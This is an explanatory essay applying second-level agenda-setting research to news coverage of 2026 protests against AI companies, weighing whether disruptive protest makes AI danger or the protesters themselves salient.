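# Second-level agenda-setting and AI risk protest: which attributes disruptive action makes salient

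## What is second-level agenda-setting and how is it measured?

Second-level agenda-setting is a theory in communication research about how news shapes the picture people have of a subject. First-level agenda-setting, the older idea, concerns which subjects people think about, since issues that fill the news come to seem important to the public. The second level concerns which attributes of a subject people think about. Reporters can mention only a few of the many things that are true of an issue, a politician or a movement, and people tend to describe it by the ones that news outlets repeat. Journalism scholars developed the theory mainly by studying election candidates. It applies just as directly to protest against advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where activists want the public to understand a danger but reporters may write about the activists instead.

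On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, went public, and more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police handcuffed at least four of them for blocking the front doors. The local site Mission Local covered the event in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026), a headline about the protesters and their arrest. The article also reported that Anthropic, in the paperwork for its share sale, had warned that advanced AI systems could act on their own and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the demonstrators had come to remind people of this warning. The headline could have instead been "Protesters: Anthropic itself warned of AI danger to humanity", which would have been just as accurate.

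Other newsrooms made similar choices. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) put the arrests in its title and mentioned AI risk only in its summary line. Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026) led with the company. Someone who skimmed those headlines would have learned that there was trouble outside an AI firm, but not why. If most news of AI protest looks like this, disruptive protest may make people think more about activists but not about AI risk.

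AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI does serious harm, either because people misuse it or because the systems escape human control. Protest groups make different demands. PauseAI campaigns for a moratorium on advanced systems, and about 1,000 people came to its rally on 21 November 2026, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). StopAI uses blockades, and its co-founder Guido Reichstadter was one of the four people arrested at Anthropic's doors. The demonstrators there demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design, train or refine themselves.

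Stop the AI Race has one demand, which is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing work on the most advanced models if all the other major companies credibly do the same, as Sloan explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) after joining its July march. The group had taken its call for a conditional pause to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, as Campbell reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026). Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded another group, Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the walkout it organised on 20 October across 50 US cities and college campuses. One sign outside OpenAI's San Francisco office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and a passer-by who saw only that sign would think about water.

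### Objects, attributes and salience

In agenda-setting research, an object is anything a person can hold an opinion about, such as an issue, a candidate or an institution. In *An Expanded Perspective on Agenda-Setting Effects*, Guo, Vu and McCombs (2012) favor this abstract term because it leads naturally to the idea that objects have attributes, the traits and features that people ascribe to them. In their example, the attributes of the Iraq War included military operations, international public opinion and political support at home. "Could escape human control", "takes jobs" and "uses a lot of water" are attributes of AI in the same sense.

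Salience means prominence. An attribute is salient in the news if outlets mention it often or conspicuously, and salient among the public if people readily mention it when asked. An agenda is a list of objects or attributes ranked by salience. First-level agenda-setting occurs when objects that are salient in the news become salient among the public as a result. Second-level agenda-setting, or attribute agenda-setting, is the same process for attributes.

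The two Anthropic headlines therefore differ in more than an attribute. Pho's is about one object, the protesters, and ascribes arrest to them. The invented one ascribes danger to another object, AI. It pays to keep the two apart, because news could make protesters far more salient and leave every attribute of AI where it was. (Whether people come to link the two in their minds is a matter for a newer "third level" of the theory, network agenda-setting.)

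Weaver, McCombs and Shaw acknowledge in *Agenda-Setting Research* that the word "level" can mislead, because it suggests that attributes are always more specific than objects, and they need not be. AI risk can be an attribute of AI in one study and an object with its own attributes in another, so researchers have to decide which it is before they start counting.

Descriptions also have a tone. *Candidate Images in Spanish Elections*, a 1997 study of local elections in Pamplona by McCombs, Llamas and colleagues, recorded a substantive and an affective attribute for descriptions of candidates. The substantive attribute was whether the description concerned ideology, qualifications or personality, and the affective attribute was whether it was positive, neutral or negative.

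News about protests can also be coded for both substantive attributes and tone. Katsuyama's station described the demonstrators at Anthropic as "AI researchers and community members", a substantive attribute in a neutral tone. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) is a conservative blog's post about a September march. Its title is dismissive, but the post also mentions rogue agents and human extinction. Coders who counted only substantive attributes would credit the post with publicising the danger and miss that Eastman raised it in order to dismiss it.

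### From what to think about to how to think about it

Agenda-setting theory grew out of a 1963 remark by the political scientist Bernard Cohen that the press may often fail to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009) recounts that Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw used the remark to sum up their early idea of agenda-setting, for which they had found evidence in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign.

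They asked 100 registered voters who had not yet committed to a candidate what concerned them most, and which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians said. They also analysed the political news in nine sources those voters used: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. Five issues stood out. Foreign policy ranked first and law and order second both among voters and in the news, and the two rankings matched almost perfectly.

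Later studies found a weaker match between the news and public agendas. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wanta and Ghanem in which the average correlation between the two was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. According to Weaver and colleagues, the evidence for agenda-setting is strongest on issues that do not directly affect most people, such as foreign policy. If the same is true of attributes, which is an assumption, news should have more influence on whether people think about AI escaping human control than on whether they think about a data centre being built near their home.

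All of this concerned objects. Most of what people know about distant objects also comes from the news, and McCombs and colleagues concluded in 1997 that Cohen's formula was too narrow. They revised it to say that the news media tell us what to think about and also "how to think about it". Shaw described the same second level in the later review with Weaver and McCombs.

Weiss thinks McCombs's revisions partly contradict the original theory, which did not claim that news shapes opinions. The contradiction looks smaller for substantive attributes. McCombs and colleagues allowed that news may not dictate what voters think of a candidate, but said it guides what they find worth saying about one. Weiss has a point about affective attributes, because a list of favourable and unfavourable remarks is very close to an opinion.

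Second-level agenda-setting also overlaps with framing. McCombs and Weaver both use Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is making some aspects of something more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. McCombs treats framing as choosing a few related attributes. Weaver and colleagues report that others disagree because many frames are arguments, and an argument such as "guns deter crime" is more than a characteristic of guns. The same difficulty arises with AI. "Could escape human control" is plainly an attribute, but "Companies are racing each other, so only a treaty can stop them" contains a cause and a remedy, and coding it as "company conduct" loses the reasoning.

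### Coding the news and asking the public

Researchers choose a period, outlets and attribute categories, then mark each attribute that appears in the texts. In McCombs and colleagues' Pamplona study, ten coders worked statement by statement. They had read the voters' survey answers beforehand, so their instructions covered expressions that voters used. They marked a remark as neutral unless it openly favoured or harmed the candidate, and they considered its context, so "he is a leftist" was negative from an opponent but neutral in a factual report. To check that the coders agreed with one another, the researchers had them try out the scheme first, and their codings had a median correlation of 0.91.

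The categories a study uses largely determine what it can find. Marschlich (2021), in a guide to measuring attribute salience, gives the scheme that Zhang and colleagues applied to news of the 2014 Hong Kong protests. Its substantive categories are broad, such as conflict, human interest, responsibility and proposed solution, and it has a separate code for tone. Chance-corrected agreement between coders was 0.76. Researchers could use a similar scheme to measure whether AI protest news dwells on conflict. They would need categories specific to AI to distinguish fear of losing control of AI from fear of losing a job, since a broad scheme would treat both as consequences.

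The unit of coding also affects which attributes a coder records. A coder who took only the headline of Pho's article would record an arrest. One who coded the article's opening statement by statement would record a fairly mixed set of attributes. The protesters' attributes would include their number, the handcuffs, the blocked doors, the chanting and the rain gear. AI's would include the company's warning of existential risk, the possibility that systems act on their own, and the self-improvement that demonstrators wanted to ban.

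Researchers then measure which attributes are salient to the public, usually with an open question, because a list of ready-made answers would remind people of attributes they had not thought of. Within days of the vote, McCombs and colleagues telephoned 299 Pamplona voters and asked what they would tell a friend who knew nothing about each candidate. A version for AI might be: "A friend has been away for years and has never heard of advanced AI. What would you tell them about it?" Coders then sort the answers into the same categories they used for the news.

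Even an open question draws attention to whatever it names. In Pamplona the candidates for mayor received 23 per cent of the attention that television news gave to candidates and 15 per cent of newspaper stories, yet they accounted for 42 per cent of voters' descriptions. McCombs and colleagues attributed this to their questionnaire, which asked about every candidate in turn. A survey that asks "what would you tell a friend about the AI protesters?" will likewise collect many remarks about protesters, including from people who had not thought about them before. It is safer to ask about AI first and see whether respondents mention protesters.

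### Ranking the lists

With both sets of answers coded, researchers count the mentions of each attribute, rank the two lists and calculate how well the ranks agree. A common measure is Spearman's rho, which runs from 1 for identical order through 0 to −1 for exactly reversed order. For *n* attributes without ties, where *d* is the difference between an attribute's two ranks,

rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1).

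The figures below are invented.

| Attribute of AI | News rank | Public rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Jobs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Data centres | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Company conduct | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 10. With five attributes, rho is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5.

The correlation shows little more than that the two orders agree moderately. It would be weak evidence that they are linked at all. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and 27 of those give a rho of 0.5 or more, so a random order would agree at least this well more than one time in five. McCombs and colleagues had the same problem with small numbers of categories, and partly for that reason they accepted a looser significance threshold than the usual 5 per cent.

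Rho also doesn't show where the lists disagree. In the table, the news ranks loss of control first and the public ranks it third. If the public instead ranked loss of control first, data centres second, jobs third, company conduct fourth and misuse fifth, the squared differences would again sum to 10 and rho would again be 0.5, even though the news and the public would now have the same top attribute. That difference matters a lot to an activist who wants people to worry about losing control of AI.

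Ranks also discard quantities, so loss of control would rank above jobs whether it had ten times as many mentions or only one more. Because both lists are totals, rho cannot show that the people who saw the coverage are the ones who gave the matching answers. The table lists only attributes of AI, so a study of how news portrays protesters needs a second pair of lists.

### Why the news has to come first

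If the survey took place in the same week as the coverage, the public might have picked up its attributes from the news, or editors might have picked them up from the public. Weiss notes that some scholars think outlets mostly respond to what their audiences want. Both might also have reacted to the same event. A frightening incident at an AI company could put loss of control at the top of both lists even if neither the news nor the public had influenced the other.

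Measuring news coverage before public opinion partly addresses the question of which influenced the other. What people say in June cannot have caused what newspapers printed in May, but it might reflect what people already thought in April. Better designs therefore measure the attribute lists of both the news and the public at least twice. Researchers then compare the correlation between earlier news and later opinion with the correlation between earlier opinion and later news. If the first is clearly stronger, it is more plausible that the news influenced the public than the reverse. A panel study of the 1976 US presidential election, which McCombs and colleagues cite as early evidence for the second level, used such lagged comparisons between the *Chicago Tribune* and Illinois voters.

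The Pamplona researchers coded news from 12 to 26 May 1995 and surveyed voters only once, from 1 to 5 June. They acknowledged that the correlations they found are necessary for the theory but do not prove cause. They suspected that their strongest match, between one newspaper's tone and voters' tone, might reflect people choosing a paper that already shared their views. Someone who already fears AI may well seek out stories about its dangers, and leaving time between the coverage and the survey does not remove that problem. An experiment could remove it by randomly assigning readers one of the two Anthropic headlines and then asking each group to describe AI, but it would measure only the effect of one story, read once, by people whom a researcher had asked to read it.

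## Does the public adopt the attributes that news stresses?

The public often adopts the attributes that news stresses. Voters in Spain, Taiwan, Israel and the United States have tended to describe candidates in the terms that newspapers and television used. For issues, which include AI risk, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. But AI protesters, like candidates, are people in the news, so research on candidates may be a better guide to how readers will picture the protesters than to how they will picture the danger.

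### Candidates

In Pamplona, McCombs and colleagues made 16 comparisons between voters' descriptions of candidates and the news and advertising about them. Seven of the correlations were significant at their 10 per cent threshold, where chance would have produced one or two. These seven included four of the six comparisons of tone but only three of the ten comparisons of substantive attributes.

Voters emphasized candidates' personalities more than news coverage did. Personality made up 68 per cent of their substantive remarks about candidates for the regional parliament and 60 per cent of those about candidates for mayor, but at most 41 per cent of the descriptions in newspaper stories or television news. People apparently like to talk about character. If they treat activists the same way, an article that gives equal space to protesters' demands and personalities will leave readers remembering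 mostly the personalities.

McCombs, Lopez-Escobar and Llamas ran a more demanding test on Spain's 1996 general election, published in 2000. For each of the three candidates for prime minister, they sorted descriptions into 15 cells (five substantive categories in three tones). Weaver and colleagues report median correlations with voters' descriptions of 0.81 for two national newspapers, 0.70 for two local ones, 0.52 for national television news and 0.44 for television advertisements. In *Agenda-Setting Effects and Attitude Strength*, Kiousis and McCombs (2004) report a median of 0.72 across all 21 comparisons. A correlation that high across 15 cells is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the agreement may not be due to the news, though, because a category that hardly anyone uses will rank low on both lists anyway.

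Studies of election candidates differ on whether the tone of news coverage carries over to voters. In Taipei's 1994 mayoral election, King found that voters' images of three candidates matched those in two major newspapers, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.75, but not those in a smaller opposition paper. The newspapers seemed to influence which attributes voters mentioned, but whether voters meant them favorably depended more on their age, education, ethnicity and party. In Pamplona, the match between news and voters had been strongest for tone. Weaver and colleagues favor the Taipei finding because many other studies have found that news affects what people know more than what they feel. If they are right, hostile coverage of a blockade would make people more aware that activists block doors without necessarily making them dislike the activists.

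Golan and Wanta's 2001 study of the New Hampshire primary belongs to the same line of research on candidates.

### Issues

Two of the earliest tests of attributes concerned issues, though they predate the term "second-level". In Benton and Frazier's (1976) study of the economy, the problems, causes and solutions that people named correlated with newspaper coverage at 0.81, and their arguments for and against the solutions correlated at 0.68. Television news had no such effect. The newspaper results are encouraging for activists who want to convey a cause and a remedy, such as a race between companies and a treaty to stop it. Cohen (1975) studied plans for a large man-made lake in Indiana and found a correlation of 0.71 between local newspaper coverage and public views across six aspects of the project.

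Takeshita and Mikami studied political reform, the main issue in Japan's 1993 general election. News stories emphasised changes to the political system and said less about regulating politicians' conduct. People who followed more news gave more weight to changing the system, but not to regulation. This is better evidence of news influence than a match between the attributes stressed in the news and those stressed by the public, because people who follow politics closely might be expected to care more about every kind of reform. *Attribute Agenda Setting, Priming and the Media’s Influence on How to Think* linked survey answers in South Korea to television news about a government plan to move the administrative capital. The benefits and problems that the news featured prominently became more salient to the public.

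The least favourable result comes from Kim, Scheufele and Shanahan (2002), who studied an urban development dispute in a small American city. They asked residents how likely six possible consequences were, including more traffic, higher sales-tax revenue and flooding. They treated a "don't know" or a neutral answer as a sign that the consequence did not come easily to mind. People who read more of the local newspaper had more definite views, and the gap between heavy readers and non-readers varied with how often the newspaper had covered each consequence. But the consequences that came most easily to readers' minds were not ranked in the same order as the newspaper's coverage. The newspaper had stressed flooding, which came last among both heavy and moderate readers.

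McCombs and Stroud (2014), in *Psychology of Agenda-Setting Effects*, count this as a failure to replicate earlier findings. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, cite the same study as showing that attribute agenda-setting can have important influences. Both readings are defensible, because coverage can make an attribute more salient than it would otherwise have been without making it the most salient. Activists would welcome even that increase.

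The measure is also flawed because a resident who had thought hard about flooding and judged it as likely as not would count as someone who didn't have flooding in mind. A survey that asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe would have the same problem, since many people who have thought about that question are unsure of the answer.

### What salience leads to

Kiousis and McCombs examined whether heavy coverage goes with stronger attitudes. They counted 1,246 stories about 11 American political figures in seven news outlets over the five months before the 1996 presidential election, then compared the counts with a survey of 1,714 people. Figures who got more coverage were better known, with a median correlation of 0.58 across the outlets. More people also held a non-neutral opinion of them (0.81) and rated them at the very top or bottom of a 100-point scale (0.70).

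Kiousis and McCombs's data were consistent with people forming a view of someone before that person becomes salient to them, rather than after, as is usually assumed. The link between coverage and name recognition disappeared once they controlled for whether people had an opinion, but the link between coverage and opinions remained when they controlled for recognition. Name recognition is a crude measure of salience, however. For example, 99.6 per cent of respondents recognised Hillary Clinton, so her recognition could hardly rise.

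The study also concerned the salience of objects, not of their attributes. It suggests that heavy coverage of AI protesters would leave fewer people indifferent to them, but it doesn't show whether opinion would become more or less favourable, because its measure of extreme attitudes combines positive and negative views. The nearest equivalent for an issue is Weaver's 1991 study of the US federal budget deficit, which *Thoughts on Agenda Setting, Framing, and Priming* (Weaver, 2007) summarises. People who were more concerned about the deficit knew more about its possible causes and remedies, held stronger opinions and were more likely to act politically on it, even after Weaver controlled for their use of news.

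Salience can also change the standard by which people judge something, which researchers call priming. In 1986 the US attorney general announced that officials had funded the Contras, a rebel group in Nicaragua, with money diverted from secret arms sales to Iran. Krosnick and Kinder found that people surveyed after the announcement gave foreign policy more weight in judging President Reagan than people surveyed before it. The same can happen with attributes. The South Korean study found that attributes prominent in the news affected how people evaluated the plan to move the capital. In a survey of Oregon residents, Wanta and Chang found that people who thought of President Clinton chiefly in terms of the Lewinsky scandal judged him more harshly.

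This matters for AI when people debate a policy. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as a threat to jobs may judge a treaty on training advanced models by how many jobs it would save, and conclude that it is irrelevant.

Third, a single attribute may make the whole issue seem more important. McCombs calls such an attribute a compelling argument, although it need not be an argument in the ordinary sense. In the standard example, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 per cent to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Ghanem found that public concern correlated with the amount of crime news (0.70), and somewhat more strongly with stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person (0.78).

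This is a less clear example of an attribute raising an issue's salience than Weaver and colleagues claim, because the difference between 0.70 and 0.78 is small and the threatening stories are themselves part of the total. McCombs and colleagues had earlier described the two effects only as equal in strength. A German case is more persuasive. Before the 1990 election, the tabloid *Bild* ran more and more stories about problems in the former East Germany, yet people who read it more thought those problems less important. Schoenbach and Semetko put this down to the stories' optimism. The number of stories cannot explain the result, because more stories should have made the problems seem more important.

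*Attribute agenda setting and information overload* notes that researchers have done little work on compelling arguments. Its two studies suggest that counting how often an attribute appears in a story identifies compelling arguments more efficiently than recording whether it appears at all. By that standard, one reference to extinction at the end of an article about arrests would count for little. None of these studies tested which attribute of AI might work as a compelling argument. If Texas is any guide, it would be one that feels close to people's own lives. A lost job or a new data centre nearby fits that description better than loss of control does. Protest that drew attention to jobs and data centres might therefore make people worry about AI quickly, but about something other than what PauseAI or StopAI has in mind.

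### Who adopts the attributes

News doesn't affect everyone equally. The best-known explanation is need for orientation, a concept that David Weaver introduced in the 1970s. It combines relevance (how much a person cares about a topic) with uncertainty (how much they feel they lack information about it). People high in both have a high need for orientation and turn to the news for guidance. Someone who doesn't care about a topic has a low need for orientation, however little they know about it.

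In Charlotte, North Carolina, during the 1972 presidential campaign, the correlation between the issues in the news and the issues voters named was 0.29 among people with a low need for orientation and 0.68 among people with a high one. Need for orientation also helps to explain the near-perfect correlation in Chapel Hill four years earlier, where McCombs and Shaw interviewed only undecided voters. Those voters had to make a choice in the coming election and were, almost by definition, uncertain about it.

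The same reasoning predicts larger effects on unfamiliar issues, because people cannot rely on their own experience. Palmgreen and Clarke, in *Agenda-Setting with Local and National Issues*, randomly assigned respondents to questions about local or national problems and found weaker agenda-setting for the local ones. They had expected this partly because people can observe local problems directly and discuss them with neighbours. This might explain why readers in Kim's study gave little weight to the newspaper's warnings about flooding, although the Indiana lake was also a local issue and the newspaper did influence readers there.

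Most people are uncertain about advanced AI, but they are less likely to find it relevant to them. Someone who regards loss of control as a problem for computer scientists has little need for orientation on it and will probably skim the story. A hunger strike could conceivably make the subject feel more urgent, but none of this research tested that.

Matthes (2005), in *The Need for Orientation Towards News Media*, calls need for orientation the most prominent condition for agenda-setting effects. Whether it matters for attributes is less certain. In Cohen's study of the Indiana lake, the attributes the newspaper stressed had a correlation of 0.77 with those named by people with a high need for orientation, but only 0.26 for people with a low need. In Matthes's 2008 panel study of unemployment, however, need for orientation predicted how important people thought the issue was but had no influence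 on the salience of affective attributes.

Camaj and Weaver (2013), in *Need for Orientation and Attribute Agenda-Setting During a U.S. Election Campaign*, expected need for orientation to have the influence on attribute agenda-setting that Matthes had not found. They compared coverage of Barack Obama and John McCain by NBC, the *New York Times* and National Public Radio with a 2008 national survey that asked how well seven traits, such as "honest" and "intelligent", described each man. People with a greater need for orientation paid closer attention to the news, though need for orientation was a much weaker predictor of how many days a week they used it. Need for orientation did not directly predict which traits people applied to either candidate, a result Camaj and Weaver say agrees with Matthes's. For Obama, the match with the news was closer among people with a low need for orientation.

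The findings of Matthes and of Camaj and Weaver contradict Cohen less than they seem to. Matthes tested tone. Camaj and Weaver's survey asked only about favorable traits, which mixes substance with approval, since a person can think often about a candidate's honesty and conclude that he is dishonest. The aspects of a lake that Cohen studied were mostly substantive. Need for orientation may therefore strengthen the influence of news on which dangers of AI people think about, without making them more alarmed or sympathetic. This is a guess that fits three studies, one of them from 1975.

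In 2008, ideology was a stronger predictor of whether people credited Obama and McCain with the seven traits than attention to any news medium. Conservatives were less inclined to credit Obama with them, and liberals were less inclined to credit McCain. *Two different motivations on agenda setting* reports an experiment that recorded what participants looked at on a specially built website. Need for orientation and motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information so as to reach a preferred conclusion, led to different attribute effects.

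A divided news audience may also have no single public agenda to measure. Hyun found that viewers of a partisan Fox programme tended to adopt its picture of the candidates, while viewers of the more balanced *NBC Nightly News* tended to adopt NBC's. Viewers who adopted the Fox attributes had more polarised views of the candidates, and those who adopted NBC's had less polarised views. If one outlet's audience hears that protesters are cranks and another's hears that an AI company has warned of catastrophe, a national average will describe neither audience. Audiences do overlap somewhat, since *Motivational Theories of Agenda-Setting Effects* found that people with a moderate need for orientation spent more time following several networks.

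### Is this just framing?

Scheufele (2000) objected to McCombs's view of framing as a choice of attributes, arguing that framing and agenda-setting rest on different psychology. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) developed the objection. They argue that agenda-setting works through accessibility, or how easily an idea comes to mind, and that repetition in the news is enough to make an idea accessible. Framing, they argue, works through applicability, which means that people accept a connection between two ideas. In their example, a news story suggests thinking about tax policy in terms of unemployment. Readers may already have had unemployment in mind, but now they consider it relevant to tax policy.

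Weaver takes a middle position, that framing and second-level agenda-setting are similar but framing covers more. He also suspects that framing is popular partly because it is vague. In one index of communication research, the number of articles on framing rose from 2 in the late 1970s to 165 in 2001–2005, about four times as many as on agenda-setting. Scheufele and Tewksbury also complain that the term is vague. They point out that a story about financial risks differs in content from one about social consequences, and that if "framing" covers that difference, it covers nearly all persuasion. In 2016 Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar urged researchers to use the word only for different presentations of the same information.

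The accessibility and applicability accounts predict different effects from protest news. Suppose one article on the arrests at Anthropic mentions "existential risk" six times in passing, while another mentions it once but explains that the protesters blocked the doors because the company had warned investors of catastrophe and was carrying on regardless. If the effect depends on accessibility, the first article should have the larger effect, which should reach even people who skim and fade as other news crowds it out. If it depends on applicability, the second article should have the larger effect, mainly on people who read it attentively and know enough to follow it, and the effect should last until they hear a good reason to think otherwise. A researcher could test this by questioning readers the same day and again a month later.

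Applicability also limits the damage an unflattering story can do. Scheufele and Tewksbury note that people are very unlikely to use an idea that seems irrelevant to the judgement they are making, however easily it comes to mind. A reader may vividly remember a marching robot and still not treat it as evidence about AI.

The division between the two mechanisms is probably too neat. Takeshita argued in 2006 that salience in agenda-setting research had always meant perceived importance as well as ease of recall. The standard survey question is about the most *important* problem facing the country. McCombs and Stroud cite two laboratory experiments by Miller in which accessibility did not explain agenda-setting effects. They conclude that agenda-setting can occur through either a quick response to cues in the coverage or reasoning about its content. If that is right, agenda-setting already includes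 some of the thinking that Scheufele and Tewksbury attribute only to framing.

Scheufele and Tewksbury also point out that people organise what they learn about a person around traits, but remember an issue as facts about problems and solutions. They advise caution about any theory that assumes the same process for both. A protest story covers both people and an issue, and correlations from election studies bear more directly on the belief that the activists are reckless than on the belief that AI could escape human control.

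### Does the news lead or follow?

Most of the evidence is a match between the attributes that news stresses and those the public stresses. Strömbäck and Kiousis (2010), in *A New Look at Agenda-Setting Effects*, observe that most agenda-setting studies have analysed news content and seldom looked closely at whether people saw it or paid attention to it. When researchers do measure attention, the effects can look much smaller. In Camaj and Weaver's study, the ranking of Obama's traits in the *New York Times* correlated with the public's ranking at 0.87. Among individuals, however, attention to newspapers had no significant relationship with how people rated him, and attention to television news had a significant one with a coefficient of only 0.145. The 0.87 and 0.145 figures measure different things, and treating 0.87 as the size of the effect on a typical reader would be badly misleading.

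Some studies make it more plausible that news comes first. In the 1976 panel study of Illinois voters, the median correlation between attributes in the *Chicago Tribune* and voters' later descriptions of the presidential candidates was 0.70, though that alone does not show how well earlier opinion predicted later news. During the same year's primaries, the match between *Newsweek*'s descriptions of the candidates and those of New York Democrats rose from 0.64 in mid-February to 0.83 in late March, as one would expect if voters were learning from coverage. *Candidate Image in Election Campaigns* combined three surveys during Israel's 2006 campaign with an analysis of leading newspapers, and found that opinion rose and fell with the attributes the newspapers emphasised. In the Texas case, crime was not rising, so rising crime could not have driven both the coverage and the concern.

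There is also evidence that the public influences the news. Scheufele and Tewksbury cite research by Zhou and Moy in which the public's framing of a politically charged issue substantially influenced coverage. Weaver and colleagues describe evidence of influence in both directions between presidents and the news. In one study, President Nixon's 1970 State of the Union address predicted the next month's coverage. In another, the coverage before President Carter's 1978 address appeared to have influenced Carter.

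Sources outside the newsroom supply many of the attributes. Sigal found that nearly half of the front-page stories in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* between 1949 and 1969 drew on press releases, press conferences and similar material. AI companies' press offices and protest groups' spokespeople both supply such material. If readers pick up the phrase "existential risk" from an article that took it from a company's share prospectus, the news has still passed an attribute to the public, in words that the company's lawyers chose.

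## Can an eccentric protester be an attribute of AI risk?

An eccentric protester cannot be an attribute of AI risk in the way that "could escape human control" is, because eccentricity is an attribute of the protesters, who are a separate object. Asking whether protest makes people think of "technical danger or eccentric protesters" therefore combines two questions. Someone could read about a blockade and conclude both that AI might escape control and that the protesters were odd.

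Protest itself is harder to classify. Guo and colleagues list domestic support and opposition among the attributes of the Iraq War, and by that standard "people are protesting against it" is an attribute of AI. *The Third Level of Agenda Setting in Contemporary China* (Cheng and Chan, 2015) similarly codes "public reaction", including hunger strikes and rallies, as an attribute of a school curriculum. *Deepening the concept of 'compelling arguments'* (Vu, McCombs and colleagues, 2020) instead divides climate change into its existence, effects and solutions, with no category for activists. Both approaches are defensible, but under either one, protesters' clothes are not an attribute of what they oppose.

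Protesters' attributes could still change how people see AI risk. They could take up space or attention that would otherwise go to the danger (displacement). People could come to link the danger with its odd advocates (association), or judge whether the danger is real by who is warning of it (inference). Each would look different in data, and a study designed to find one could easily miss the others.

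### Displacement

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, described the space in traditional outlets as a fixed "news-pie". An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually had seven or eight. Audiences have limits too, and people named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

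Zhu tested the idea on 48 weeks of news and polls about the US budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. News about the war and news about the deficit each drew public concern away from the other issue. But both increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. A story about protesters being arrested may likewise increase readers' concern about AI risk, if the reporter explains what the protesters feared.

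Zhu studied competition between issues, but protesters and danger compete within a single issue. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, studied a closer case. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, killing more than 300 people, blame fell on both the government and the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu. Over four months, on days with more online news about Yu, there was less about the government (standardised coefficient −0.29). The same pattern appeared in two conservative and two liberal newspapers, on Twitter (−0.36) and in blogs (−0.25). Space on Twitter and in blogs is practically unlimited, so the limiting factor may have been attention.

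However, some of this could be an artifact of how coverage was measured. Jang and Park state their hypothesis in numbers of articles but plot coverage as proportions. If their regressions also used proportions, the burst of stories about Yu's death would have lowered the government's share even if newsrooms had published as many stories about the government as before.

If coverage of AI protests displaced coverage of AI's dangers, outlets would publish fewer explanations of those dangers than they would have without the protest. Researchers would have to estimate how many explanations would otherwise have appeared, using similar weeks without protests or similar outlets that ignored the protest. In surveys, fewer people would mention the dangers when asked about AI, and the drop would be largest among those who had seen the most protest news.

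### Association

A ranked list of attributes cannot show whether people associate them with each other. "Loss of control" could be the top attribute of AI and "odd" the top attribute of protesters without anyone connecting the two. Lei Guo and Maxwell McCombs introduced network agenda-setting in 2011 to measure such connections. It assumes that people store ideas in memory as a web and that repeatedly mentioning two things together strengthens the link between them. In an example from Guo and colleagues, news that always reports the Iraq War alongside the September 11 attacks leads audiences to associate the two.

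To measure the links, researchers build a matrix, a table with the same attributes down the side and across the top. Each cell gives the number of articles that mention both attributes. A second matrix gives the number of survey respondents who mention both. The first test used ten attributes of candidates in the 2002 Texas elections. "Experience" and "competence" appeared together in 9 articles in the *Austin American-Statesman* and in 50 voters' answers.

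The researchers then calculate the correlation between matching cells of the two matrices. The cells are not independent, because a common attribute raises every number in its row, so an ordinary significance test would be misleading. They instead use the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP), in which they repeatedly shuffle the labels of one matrix and count how often the shuffled version correlates with the other matrix as strongly as the original does.

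In the Texas data, the correlation was 0.67. For the state's 2010 governor's election, Guo and McCombs asked people to write down up to five things about each candidate and draw lines between any that seemed connected. The resulting matrix had a correlation of 0.71 with the newspaper's. A third study compared national news with monthly polls on nine issues and found correlations of 0.85 for 2009, 0.66 for 2010 and 0.54 for 2011.

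These correlations are high, but they are weaker evidence of links between attributes than they seem. An attribute that appears often will also tend to appear alongside many others, so two matrices can match mainly because the same attributes are common in both. A simple ranking of the Texas attributes had already given a correlation of 0.65.

A further problem with the national polls is that two issues counted as linked if both were among the top five in the same month, even if no one had named both. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) makes this objection to Vu, Guo and McCombs's *Exploring "the World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads"* (2014), a related study of news and polls from 2007 to 2011. It adds that the same events may have shaped both networks.

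Cheng and Chan's study is the closest to AI protest. In 2012, students and parents in Hong Kong held rallies and hunger strikes against a planned school subject, Moral and National Education, which critics called brainwashing. Cheng and Chan coded 532 newspaper articles for five attributes. Public reaction, such as the hunger strikes, and public perception, such as the charge of brainwashing, were by far the most common pair, appearing together in 157 articles. Public reaction appeared with the content of the curriculum in only 38. Coverage of AI protest could similarly often report that protesters fear AI but seldom explain how AI could escape control. A coder who recorded both the fear and the explanation as "danger" would miss this difference.

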